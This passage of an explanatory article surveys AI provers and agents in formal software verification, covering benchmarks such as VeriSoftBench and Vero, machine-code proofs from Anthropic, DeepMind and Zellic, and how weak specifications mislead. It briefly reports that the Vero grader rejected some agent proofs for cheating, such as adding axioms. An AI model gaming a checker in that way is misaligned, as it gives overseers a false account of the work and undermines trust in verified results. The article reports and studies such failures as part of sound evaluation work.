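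Its success rate was 84.1% for edge cases but only 31.0% for explicit contracts, which set out a function's preconditions and postconditions. For binary search, an edge-case theorem might be that searching an empty array returns −1. The contract would cover every sorted array and is much closer to what people usually mean by a correct program. The success rate was also higher for puzzles that LeetCode labels easy (66.7%) than for those it labels hard (37.6%).

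EasyProver refuted none of the statements it failed to prove, which suggests that few of them had easy counterexamples. Some may still be false, with counterexamples too rare for Plausible to find. Others, like the merge sort theorem, are probably true but need longer proof searches.

Also, Ganguly and colleagues have tested only EasyProver on AEGIS, so the 52.7% measures EasyProver's limits and not necessarily those of AI provers in general.

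### Proving theorems in existing projects

Xin and colleagues tested provers on VeriSoftBench's 500 theorems by removing each proof and asking a model to write a new one. The theorems come from projects about compilers, programming languages, protocols and similar subjects. The researchers gave the general-purpose models eight attempts, each with up to three rounds of repair.

Xin and colleagues tested two versions of the task. In one, they gave the model only the project definitions and lemma statements that the original proof needed. In the other, they gave it as much of the project as would fit in its input, always including the relevant parts.

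| Model | Only what the proof needs | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

A real user could not provide the first version, because it requires knowing the proof in advance, but it helps separate the difficulty of finding the relevant material from the difficulty of proving the theorem. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was about six percentage points lower when it had to sort through the rest of the project. Even with exactly the right material, it failed on 59% of the theorems.

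The models in this test date from late 2025. By July 2026, Kan and colleagues had built Aria, a system based on a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7. They removed the proofs from four core parts of the Iris framework, and Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas again. It proved 79% on the first attempt and needed no more than 28 retries for any lemma. The work took 380 hours of model time, an average of about five minutes per lemma, though the hardest took 4.7 hours. Aria also proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a Rocq library about formal languages where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

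Aria's agent could read the project's files, choose its own strategy and learn from up to 30 rejected attempts. This gives it a large advantage over the models tested in VeriSoftBench, apart from any improvement in the models themselves.

Complete success on Iris does not mean that an AI system could have built Iris. Experts had chosen what to prove, as they had with the lemmas about Rust's standard library, and so had already done much of the work of breaking each hard theorem into smaller steps. Aria did better when the steps were smaller. One part of Iris consists of 49 lemmas in Rocq and 72 mostly smaller ones in Lean. On the first attempt, Aria proved 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas and 90.3% of the Lean ones, although the change of proof assistant may also have played a part.

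### Writing and verifying a whole project

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can organize a whole project. Vero has 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and an agent completes a project only if it proves all of that project's specifications. The researchers adapted 13 projects from verified software in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, and 30 from Python libraries. Each project comes with its specifications, data types and a list of the functions it needs.

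One example is a small bank ledger. This specification requires that a new account start with a balance of zero:

```lean
def spec_create_zero_balance (impl : RepoImpl) : Prop :=
  ∀ (id : AccountId) (ledger : Ledger),
    impl.accountExists id ledger = false →
    impl.getBalance id (impl.createAccount id ledger) = some 0
```

The variable `impl` stands for a complete set of the project's functions, so the same specification applies to any implementation. In one version of the task, the researchers supply the functions and the agent writes only the proofs, while in the other the agent writes both. This specification already involves three functions, and changing any of them could invalidate its proof.

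Ye and colleagues gave each agent 90 minutes per project. The table shows how many of the 43 projects it completed.

| Model | Code and proofs | Proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

No agent completed any of the ten hardest projects in either version. When writing both code and proofs, the best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 63% of the projects.

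That 63% completion rate is high for an agent that fails on one specification in eight. The average project has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would complete a project of that size about once in 5,000 tries. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in a few projects, and Ye and colleagues found that they were. Of the 16 projects the agent did not complete, nine had more than ten specifications left. The remaining specifications in those nine usually depended on the same few missing invariants, so the agent could not finish them one at a time.

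Proofs were sometimes easier when the agent also wrote the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original algorithm. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed. In other projects, agents that were free to change the code broke existing proofs or stopped the project from compiling. Overall, 13 agent-project combinations succeeded only when the agent wrote the code, and 17 succeeded only when it did not.

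### Context, lemmas and time

Context explains only a small part of the difficulty of repository work. Having to search through irrelevant definitions lowered Gemini 3 Pro's success rate by six points. The effect may be greater in very large projects. In the two largest in VeriSoftBench, the model's success rate fell from 17.6% to 10.9%.

Missing lemmas seem to matter more. Gemini 3 Pro proved 41% of 100 VeriSoftBench theorems under the usual conditions, and 65% when Xin and colleagues also gave it the statements of all the lemmas that came before each theorem in its file. They didn't provide the lemmas' proofs, so the difference comes from knowing which intermediate facts to use. Harmonic's Aristotle, which can compile the project and work through a proof in steps, proved 69% with the same lemmas, only four points more than Gemini 3 Pro.

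The completed projects in Vero support the same conclusion. Lemmas that the agents had added themselves typically made up more than 70% of the lines of proof, and in 80 of the 82 completed runs, at least one such lemma helped prove several specifications. Ye and colleagues used the best agent's completed projects to measure how long a chain of added lemmas each specification needed. In the other runs where agents wrote both code and proofs, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no added lemmas but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

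Good organization includes being willing to revise the program. All the agents settled on most of their code in the first half of the run and then worked on proofs. When they got stuck, they kept working on the proof instead of rewriting the code to make it easier to verify.

The 90-minute limit affected some agents more than others. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still adding proofs when time ran out, and they had not started on about 78% of the specifications they failed to prove. They would probably have completed more projects with more time. The best agent completed 25 projects in the first 45 minutes and only two more in the next 45. Of the specifications it failed to prove, a third failed because the project did not compile, and the grader rejected another 14% for cheating, such as adding axioms.

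Better models may well find the missing lemmas and invariants, as they have on smaller tasks. All the models in Vero and VeriSoftBench are older than the one in EasyProver. But a prover that does very well on separate functions can still fail on a project made of similar functions, because it also has to find the facts that connect them.

### Production code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks grade programs by running tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that testing is no longer enough. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests.

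One study examined whether proofs could replace tests by having Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write programs for VERINA. If a program passed its tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it incorrect.

Opus 4.6 wrote 189 programs, of which 142 passed the tests. The model proved 29 of these correct, refuted none and left 113 undecided, or 60% of the 189. GPT-5.1 proved 35 correct and left 101 undecided. On VeriBench, another set of 153 Lean tasks, each model proved only one program correct.

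Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unresolved programs are probably correct and that a stronger prover would settle more of them. EUREKA's 188 proofs on VERINA support this. The gap they measured came mainly from the limits of the models they used, each restricted to 4,096 tokens per answer, and is weak evidence of how many programs had bugs.

They also tried the method on six bugs in production software, taken from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects. The bugs came from the libraries SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy, and the projects' own tests had missed them. For each bug, they wrote a Lean model of the code before and after the fix, and a specification that only the fixed version meets.

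One of the bugs was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, the rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. The faulty version compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. The specification for the function's filter is short:

```lean
def spec (filter : List Nat → List Nat → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ perm p : List Nat, filter perm p = true →
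    ∀ pr ∈ perm.zip p, pr.1 ≠ pr.2
```

The specification requires every candidate `p` that the filter accepts to differ from the list `perm` in every position. The faulty filter compares `p` with a sorted copy of `perm` instead. If `perm` and `p` are both `[1, 0]`, the sorted copy is `[0, 1]`, which differs from `p` in both positions, so the filter wrongly accepts `p`. Tests can easily miss the bug because it has no effect when the list is already sorted.

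The six specifications and models had a median length of only 28 lines. But the researchers already knew about the bugs and wrote each specification to catch one of them. The specification above would also accept a filter that rejects every candidate. The researchers attempted about twenty bugs but left some out because the Lean versions relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project. The experiment shows that a proof can distinguish a known bug from its fix in production code, but not that someone could have written the right specification before anyone noticed the bug, or that the method works for changes across many files.

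### Memorized proofs and missing kinds of software

A model's training data may have included a benchmark's solutions. This can make a prover look better than it would be on new software, though it cannot make a false theorem pass the kernel. The risk applies to VERINA and VeriSoftBench, which use public material, and especially to Iris, whose proofs have been online for years.

Kan and colleagues cut off Aria's internet access and removed the old proofs from its files. They report that its proofs differ from the published ones, apart from trivial one-line cases. That makes copying unlikely, though a model can reuse the idea of a proof from its training data and write it differently. Their best evidence against such reuse is the 72 Lean lemmas, which had no earlier proofs in Lean, although proofs of closely related lemmas were available in Rocq.

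Vero has a similar weakness. Its Lean specifications and programs are new, but 13 of its projects come from software that people had already verified in another language. The proof often needs the same invariant in any language, so a model that has memorized the original may already have the hardest part. The projects from Python had no earlier proofs. AEGIS is less exposed to this problem because its theorem statements are new, although the puzzles behind them are public and many solutions are online.

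The benchmarks also leave out much of the software that is hardest to verify. AEGIS uses single functions that keep no state between calls, and excludes programs with hash tables. Ye and colleagues left out concurrent protocols because they are difficult to translate into Lean projects of moderate size. Aria's lemmas cover concurrency, but none of these tests required an AI system to design a new concurrent program, find the invariants for its shared data and prove that it works.

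## How closely the verified program matches the one that runs

People prove theorems about a mathematical model of a program, but users run machine code on a particular computer. The model and the machine code usually come from the same source code by different routes. For a Rust program verified with Aeneas, the routes look like this:

```
                Rust source code
               /                \
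          Aeneas                Rust compiler
             |                        |
        Lean model              machine code and libraries
             |                        |
         theorem                operating system and processor
```

Lean's kernel does not detect errors that produce a theorem about the wrong program, or errors that make the computer behave differently from the source code.

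Everything else in the diagram belongs to the trusted base. The Ethereum Foundation has listed the parts of this base for its work on SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine for RISC-V programs. RISC-V is an openly published instruction set, which defines the basic operations a processor can carry out. Anyone relying on the theorems has to trust the official RISC-V description, the tools that convert this description and the Rust code into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms. Anyone who runs the resulting Lean code also has to trust Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory and files for Lean programs.

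### Errors in translation

One of the CPython functions that Andrews and Zhang's agents copied into Lean works out how many numbers Python's `range` produces. For example, `range(-1, 1)` produces −1 and 0, so the answer is 2. With a step of 1, the C code computes 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) using unsigned 64-bit numbers:

1. It subtracts 1 from `hi`, which is 1, and gets 0.
2. It converts `lo`, which is −1, to an unsigned number and gets 2⁶⁴ − 1.
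3. It subtracts the second result from the first. The difference is below zero, so it wraps around to 1.
4. It adds 1 and gets 2.

The Lean copy has its own subtraction, `usub`, which wraps around in the same way. With Lean's ordinary subtraction on natural numbers, the third step would give 0 and the final answer would be 1. Someone could then prove theorems about the copy that were false of Python.

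One test with a negative starting value would reveal this mistake. Rarer differences are harder to find, so Andrews and Zhang also had a second agent review each copy and its proofs. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the accepted work covered 16% of CPython.

The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. An imperfect model matters less for finding bugs, because people can try each suspected bug on the real program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a similar case in *The proof is in the spec*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but don't think it shows that the remaining code is correct.

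A second proof can replace some of the testing. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a team verified the rules that ensure accounts on the Monad blockchain can pay their fees. The team first proved a property of a model, and later proved that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. The second proof still requires trusting a mathematical description of C++, but many projects can share and test that description, while a hand-written copy of a function serves only one project.

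### Errors in compilation

A compiler bug can turn correct source code into faulty machine code without invalidating a proof about the source. CompCert, a verified C compiler, was built to prevent such bugs.

In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They found bugs in the unverified part of the CompCert compiler, but none in its verified optimization steps. Most software is compiled with unverified compilers, including GCC, Clang and the standard Rust compiler.

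Even a correct compiler can remove a security property of the source code. Cryptographic code often avoids branching on secret data, because an attacker who can time the program might learn which branch it took. A compiler may replace such code with a branch, since the result is the same. A proof about the function's result would still hold, but the program would leak information through its timing.

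### The buffer overflow beneath a verified zlib

lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura presented, shows what can go wrong below the source code. Its main theorem is that decompression reverses compression. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and asked a Claude agent to attack the remaining code, without telling it that the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzz testers for about 19 hours, executed the program more than 105 million times, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

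The agent found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, an error that writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. To create an array with room for n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The sum is a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to 23 if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1. The runtime then reads a file into this tiny block as though it had room for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes.

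The overflow is the same kind of mistake as the one in Bentley's binary search. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it by giving 2⁶⁴ − 1 as the size of its compressed data. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

No theorem about lean-zip's compression could have exposed the memory fault in Lean's runtime, because a byte array in Lean's logic is just a sequence of bytes, without a block of memory that might be too small. Lean users trust the runtime to make the computer behave as the logic describes. Lean's official kernel runs on the same runtime, which is how a memory fault there could lead to one of the false proofs that Selsam found.

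The agent's other discovery was a bug in lean-zip itself. A ZIP file of the same size could have headers that listed several exabytes of data, and lean-zip would crash trying to allocate the memory. The theorems don't cover the code that reads these headers. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the listed size with the size of the file. The same check in lean-zip would have stopped both malicious files, although the runtime bug would have remained for other Lean programs.

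The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code. This is only partly evidence of the proofs' value, because Lean is a memory-safe language and an unverified Lean program would also avoid most of the overflows that have affected zlib in C.

### The operating system and the processor

A program depends on the operating system for its input, output and memory. On Linux, a program that asks for 1,000 bytes from a file or network connection may receive only 600. If the verification model assumes that Linux always delivers the full amount, someone could prove the program safe even though it would then process 400 bytes left over from earlier data.

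Processors can have bugs too. In 1994 some Intel Pentium chips divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A proof that uses the correct rule for division doesn't apply to those chips. Memory can also change without an instruction to change it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory locations so often that bits flip in neighboring ones, which may belong to another program.

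Most verification projects accept these risks, because compilers, runtimes and ordinary application code fail far more often than processors do. Many programs also share the same operating system and processor, so faults there are more likely to be found.

### Proofs about machine code

Three projects announced in October and November 2026 proved theorems about finished machine code, so their proofs do not rely on the compiler being correct. Their models describe the processor's registers (small storage locations inside it), its memory, and how each instruction affects them.

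On a 32-bit RISC-V processor, the repaired midpoint function from binary search needs four instructions:

```
sub   a1, a1, a0     # a1 becomes hi - lo
srli  a1, a1, 1      # a1 becomes half of that, rounded down
add   a0, a0, a1     # a0 becomes lo plus that half
ret                  # return to the caller
```

At the start, register `a0` holds `lo` and `a1` holds `hi`. If they are 4 and 10, the first instruction puts 6 in `a1`, the second replaces it with 3, and the third puts 7 in `a0`. The theorem is that, for any `lo` and `hi` with lo ≤ hi, the processor returns to the caller after these four steps with the correct midpoint in `a0` and the memory unchanged.

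A proof at this level can't repeat Bentley's mistake, because the registers in the model hold only 32 bits.

Machine code is harder to reason about than source code because it has no variables, types or arrays. To read an array element such as `a[mid]`, the processor calculates an address, and the proof must show that this address lies within the array. For every write, the proof must also show that the processor doesn't change another array, the program's instructions or the function's return address. Safe Rust rules out such errors for the whole program at once.

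Loops are also harder to verify in machine code, because the invariant has to describe the loop as compiled, even if a programmer would find that form hard to recognize. The compiler may keep `lo` in a register and `hi` in memory, or combine several passes of the loop into one.

Another way to avoid trusting a compiler is to write programs directly in assembly, a readable form of machine code. In research notes published by zkSecurity, AI agents write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean. The programs run inside virtual machines that produce cryptographic proofs of what they computed. When such a program fails, the public record consists mostly of meaningless numbers, so finding the bug afterwards can be impossible.

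### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest of the machine-code projects came from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzz-tests widely used open-source software.

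A fuzz test needs a small function that passes generated input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem used these functions as a source of specifications. The following made-up example reads a name from its input, with the first byte giving the name's length:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  char name[16];
  if (size < 1 || size - 1 < data[0]) return 0;
  memcpy(name, data + 1, data[0]);
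  find_user(name, data[0]);
  return 0;
}
```

The second line of the function checks that the input contains as many bytes as its declared length. But `name` has room for only 16 bytes, and the declared length can be up to 255.

A fuzz tester would find this bug almost immediately, but it would have much more trouble if the program first required a correct eight-byte checksum. A random input has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of passing that check, so at a million tests per second the first success would take more than half a million years on average. Good fuzz testers don't choose inputs entirely at random, but checksums still hinder them.

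In simplified Rocq notation, the theorem corresponding to the example is:

```coq
Theorem find_user_safe : forall input : list byte,
  length input < limit ->
  exits_normally (run (load binary input)).
```

The proof proceeds through the machine code, and at the copying step it must establish that the name fits in 16 bytes. The earlier check doesn't guarantee this, and trying to prove it leads to a counterexample, the number 17 followed by 17 more bytes. Once someone adds a check for names that are too long, the proof can be completed, but it then applies to the corrected program, not the version people already have.

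According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved theorems for 239 fuzz-test functions. Each theorem guarantees that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far more than testing could cover.

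Proving memory safety for machine code requires information about where each buffer ends, because the instructions alone don't show it. If a program writes past the end of the buffer `name` but stays within its own memory, the processor keeps running as usual. Fuzz testers normally catch such errors by compiling extra checks into the program, which stop it at the first bad write.

### The size and cost of the proofs

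The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 lines for each test function. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

This comes to 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 proofs have about 23 lines per line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. If it becomes five, the machine-code proofs are about seven times as long as seL4's for the same amount of source code. They also establish less, since the seL4 proofs show that the kernel meets its specification, not only that it doesn't crash.

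The work took a few weeks. Its cost is harder to estimate from the length of the proofs. If Claude wrote each of the 180 million lines once, at ten tokens per line, the output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or $90,000 at the $50 per million tokens assumed earlier for Fermat's Last Theorem. But the Fermat project used about 460 output tokens for each line of the final proof, because the agents also reasoned, sent messages and made failed attempts. At that rate, the proofs would cost about $4 million, or $17,000 per test function. The true cost could be well below that, because machine-code proofs are very repetitive and programs may have generated many of the lines.

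Even $17,000 is a small amount to spend on a library that thousands of products depend on, but it is a lot for a program that one company uses and changes every week.

### The bugs and what the theorems cover

OpenNET reported that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These fixes may be the most useful result in the short term, because they help everyone who installs a corrected version, whatever processor they use.

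The theorems assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux behaves on RISC-V, as EconoTimes reported. The binaries are static, meaning they contain the library code they use, so the proof covers the C library too. But most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, in programs that load a shared C library when they start, so both the machine code and the C library differ from those in the proof.

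These users still get some reassurance from the theorems. If a program is safe on RISC-V but crashes on x86, the cause must be something that differs between the two, such as the compiler's output, the C library, or code written specially for x86. Compression and media libraries often include such code, in the form of hand-optimized routines for popular processors.

Some of the attempted programs remained unproved. Anthropic planned to publish their specifications, the proofs for programs that had needed no changes, and the unreleased parts of the trusted base. This would let other people attempt the missing proofs and check the assumptions behind the finished ones.

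The researchers also tried to prove stronger properties than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior.

That description could be wrong, so the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed for 99.95% of them. The other roughly 850 programs all gave different results because of edge cases the researchers already knew about.

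### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

Google DeepMind used machine-code proofs for a much more complicated property, the security of encrypted messages. Its system, AlphaProof Code, verified parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

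The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake by which two people's devices agree on their first secret key. It combines a conventional key exchange with one designed to resist quantum computers, so that an attacker has to break both. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation continues. Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorems establish four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the key that the two devices agree on.
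- Authentication: each device is communicating with the one it believes it is.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, the conversation becomes secure again once the devices have exchanged new key material.

Proving that a protocol's machine code is secure requires two kinds of argument. One shows that the instructions carry out the protocol's steps, and the other shows that those steps keep an attacker out.

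The second argument depends on how the proof describes the attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues give both symbolic and computational proofs. In a symbolic proof, an encrypted message is an expression such as `enc(k, m)`, and an attacker can recover `m` only by obtaining the key `k`. This assumes the encryption itself is perfect, so the proof covers only flaws in how the protocol uses it.

In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker can run any efficient algorithm on them. The theorem limits the attacker's chance of success if certain mathematical problems are hard. For a handshake such as PQXDH, these problems normally include breaking the elliptic-curve key exchange and the quantum-resistant lattice-based method. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A proof that an efficient attacker could never break this kind of encryption would also prove that P ≠ NP.

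### How DeepMind's agents worked

AlphaProof Code divides the work between people and several kinds of agent:

1. One agent writes specifications in Lean with guidance from human experts.
2. A formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of most smartphones, gives the meaning of the machine code.
3. A team of other agents searches for the proofs without human help.
4. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved.

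The last step serves the same purpose as Comparator.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof. The trusted lines contain the specifications and the description of AArch64. Reading them once at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours, or more than six working weeks. Schock (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* that the whole process took four weeks, and that DeepMind compared this with the years that teams of experts had previously needed for such work.

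DeepMind also gave a lower figure of "over three million lines" of proof, in the summary attached to its blog post, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026). News reports on the day of the announcement already gave more than six million, so the summary may contain an older count or one that left out part of the proofs. According to Schock, people had to review only about 1% of the code. That fits the lower figure better, since the 26,000 trusted lines are 0.9% of three million lines but only 0.4% of 6.5 million.

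As a test, DeepMind put two old bugs back into a copy of the Signal code. Schock reported that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence of insecurity than a failed attempt to prove the code secure.

### The binary that DeepMind verified

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind compiled and verified a harness, a small program that uses libsignal to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. The proof does not cover the Signal app itself, group conversations, or the rest of libsignal.

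The library code in the harness is unmodified, but the machine code on a user's phone is compiled separately. The phone version may use a different compiler or settings, and it also contains the app's own code. A flaw in the app could reveal a message before libsignal encrypts it or after it decrypts it. Ganglani (2026) makes the general point in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that DeepMind did not prove that Signal has "zero bugs".

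DeepMind's proofs are still much closer to the software people run than earlier work on protocols like Signal's. Researchers had usually proved that a description of the protocol was secure and relied on testing and review to check the code. A programmer could then introduce a flaw that was not in the description, for example by failing to erase an old key. The proofs rule out such errors in the harness, and would also rule them out in the phone app if its compiler preserved the relevant behavior of the same code.

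### Zellic's proof for x86

Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began work on formally verifying x86 binaries in September 2026. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a Lean proof about an x86 program running on Linux, from when the system starts the program until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

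The program uses glibc, the C library found on most Linux computers. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a smaller alternative. For a simple C program, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before the program's own code starts running.

The function `strcmp` compares two pieces of text. Musl's version compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four jumps. Glibc contains several versions and chooses one to suit the processor. On Zellic's machine, it chose one with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, which uses special operations to compare many bytes at once. Since glibc calls `strcmp` during start-up, even a proof about a trivial program has to cover this code.

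Zellic's proof assumes the exact processor model of its test machine. glibc chooses code to suit the processor, so on another model it might use a different `strcmp`, which the proof does not cover. The proof also assumes that every request to Linux for memory succeeds and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up. It guarantees only that every run that reaches the main function ends as specified, and that the program's output before then is restricted. The theorem would therefore hold even for a program that always crashed immediately. One successful run shows that the program doesn't always crash on the test machine, but not that start-up always succeeds.

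Zellic's work covers far fewer programs than Anthropic and Theorem's. Its main contribution is the model of x86 and Linux, which later proofs can reuse. People have to check that model only once, so the effort per program falls as the number of proofs grows.

### Choosing between source code and machine code

The table compares the trusted base for a Rust program translated into Lean with that for a static binary.

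| Layer | Proof about translated Rust | Proof about a static binary |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | trust the translator | trust the tool that loads the binary into the proof assistant |
| Compiler | trust it | no need to trust it |
| Libraries | trust them, or translate and prove them too | the proof covers them, because they are in the binary |
| Operating system | trust it and any assumptions about its behavior | trust the model of its behavior |
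| Processor | trust it | trust the model of its instructions, and that the chip follows it |

A machine-code model is large, but it can be simpler than a model of a programming language. Leip argues that using one reduces the trusted base both because of this simplicity and because the compiler no longer has to be trusted. A machine-code model also works for programs in any language, including those that mix languages or contain hand-written assembly.

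A translator handles only the parts of a language that its developers have covered. In the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM Verification Project, engineers translated parts of two Rust libraries for cryptographic proofs, Plonky3 and RISC Zero, into Lean. The AI prover Aleph completed the proofs of two theorems about limits on a number that Plonky3 calculates. Both had contained a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Other proofs needed manual work. The engineers also encountered Rust code that the translators Aeneas and Hax could not handle, lemmas missing from the libraries, and tools that required different versions of Lean.

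Despite these problems, proofs about source code have advantages. They are shorter, and people can relate each step to the program they wrote. The same theorem also applies to every processor the program is compiled for, as long as the compiler is correct. Google is also working on this approach with *anneal*, an open-source project for verifying Rust programs in Lean.

Machine-code verification now looks practical for more than a few small programs because AI systems have made the length of a proof matter less. It suits a program that one organization compiles and many people run as the same binary, such as the firmware in a device. Many libraries have no single binary, because thousands of projects compile them with their own settings. For those libraries, a source-level proof covers more of the software in use, even though it leaves the compiler in the trusted base.

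## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof can cover the exact machine code on a user's phone and still be useless, because it may establish a property that nobody needed. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether it is the right statement. A specification can go wrong in four ways:

- A false specification rules out even a correct program.
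- A vacuous specification has preconditions that no input can meet, so it requires nothing.
- A specification that is too weak accepts programs that nobody would want.
- A specification can also be exact and complete but describe the wrong requirement.

The table gives an example of each fault for a function that sorts a list.

| Fault | Specification | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| False | Each element of the output is greater than the one before it, and the output rearranges the input. | No program can do this for the list [1, 1]. |
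| Vacuous | If the input has fewer than 0 elements, the output is in order. | Every program passes. |
| Too weak | The output is in order. | A program that always returns an empty list passes. |
| Wrong requirement | The output lists the names in order of their characters' numeric codes. | A program that puts "Zoe" before "adam" passes, because capitals have lower codes. |

Only the false specification makes a proof impossible. In the other three cases, an AI system can find a proof, Lean accepts it, and the result looks like any other verified program.

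A single wrong type can make a statement vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the company Runtime Verification, describe a test of autoformalization, which is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool produced this:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
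```

The type `ℕ` makes x a natural number. The first powers of 3 are 1, 3 and 9, so no natural number satisfies the hypothesis `h`. Since anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, the theorem has a valid proof, although the original step was wrong.

### What "the output is sorted" leaves out

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how developers tell AI systems what to build, recommends testing general properties instead of single examples. Its sample test runs a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checks that no element of the output is greater than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes this test every time, and it also has a proof:

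```lean
def InOrder (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem empty_passes : InOrder (fun _ => []) := by
  intro xs
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that every element is at most as large as each element after it. An empty list has no elements to compare, so the condition holds.

The usual repair is to require that the output also rearranges the input, which Lean calls a permutation:

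```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

Returning the empty list now fails for any input that has elements. Dropping duplicates also fails, because `Perm` requires each number to appear as often as it did in the input. For a list of numbers, these two conditions allow exactly one output.

The two conditions allow several answers when the elements are records. Suppose a mail program sorts messages by sender, and Ana has sent one at 9:00 and another at 10:00. Either order of Ana's messages satisfies both conditions. A user who had already sorted the mail by time will expect the 9:00 message to stay first. A sort that keeps equal elements in their original order is called stable, and the specification has to require stability separately.

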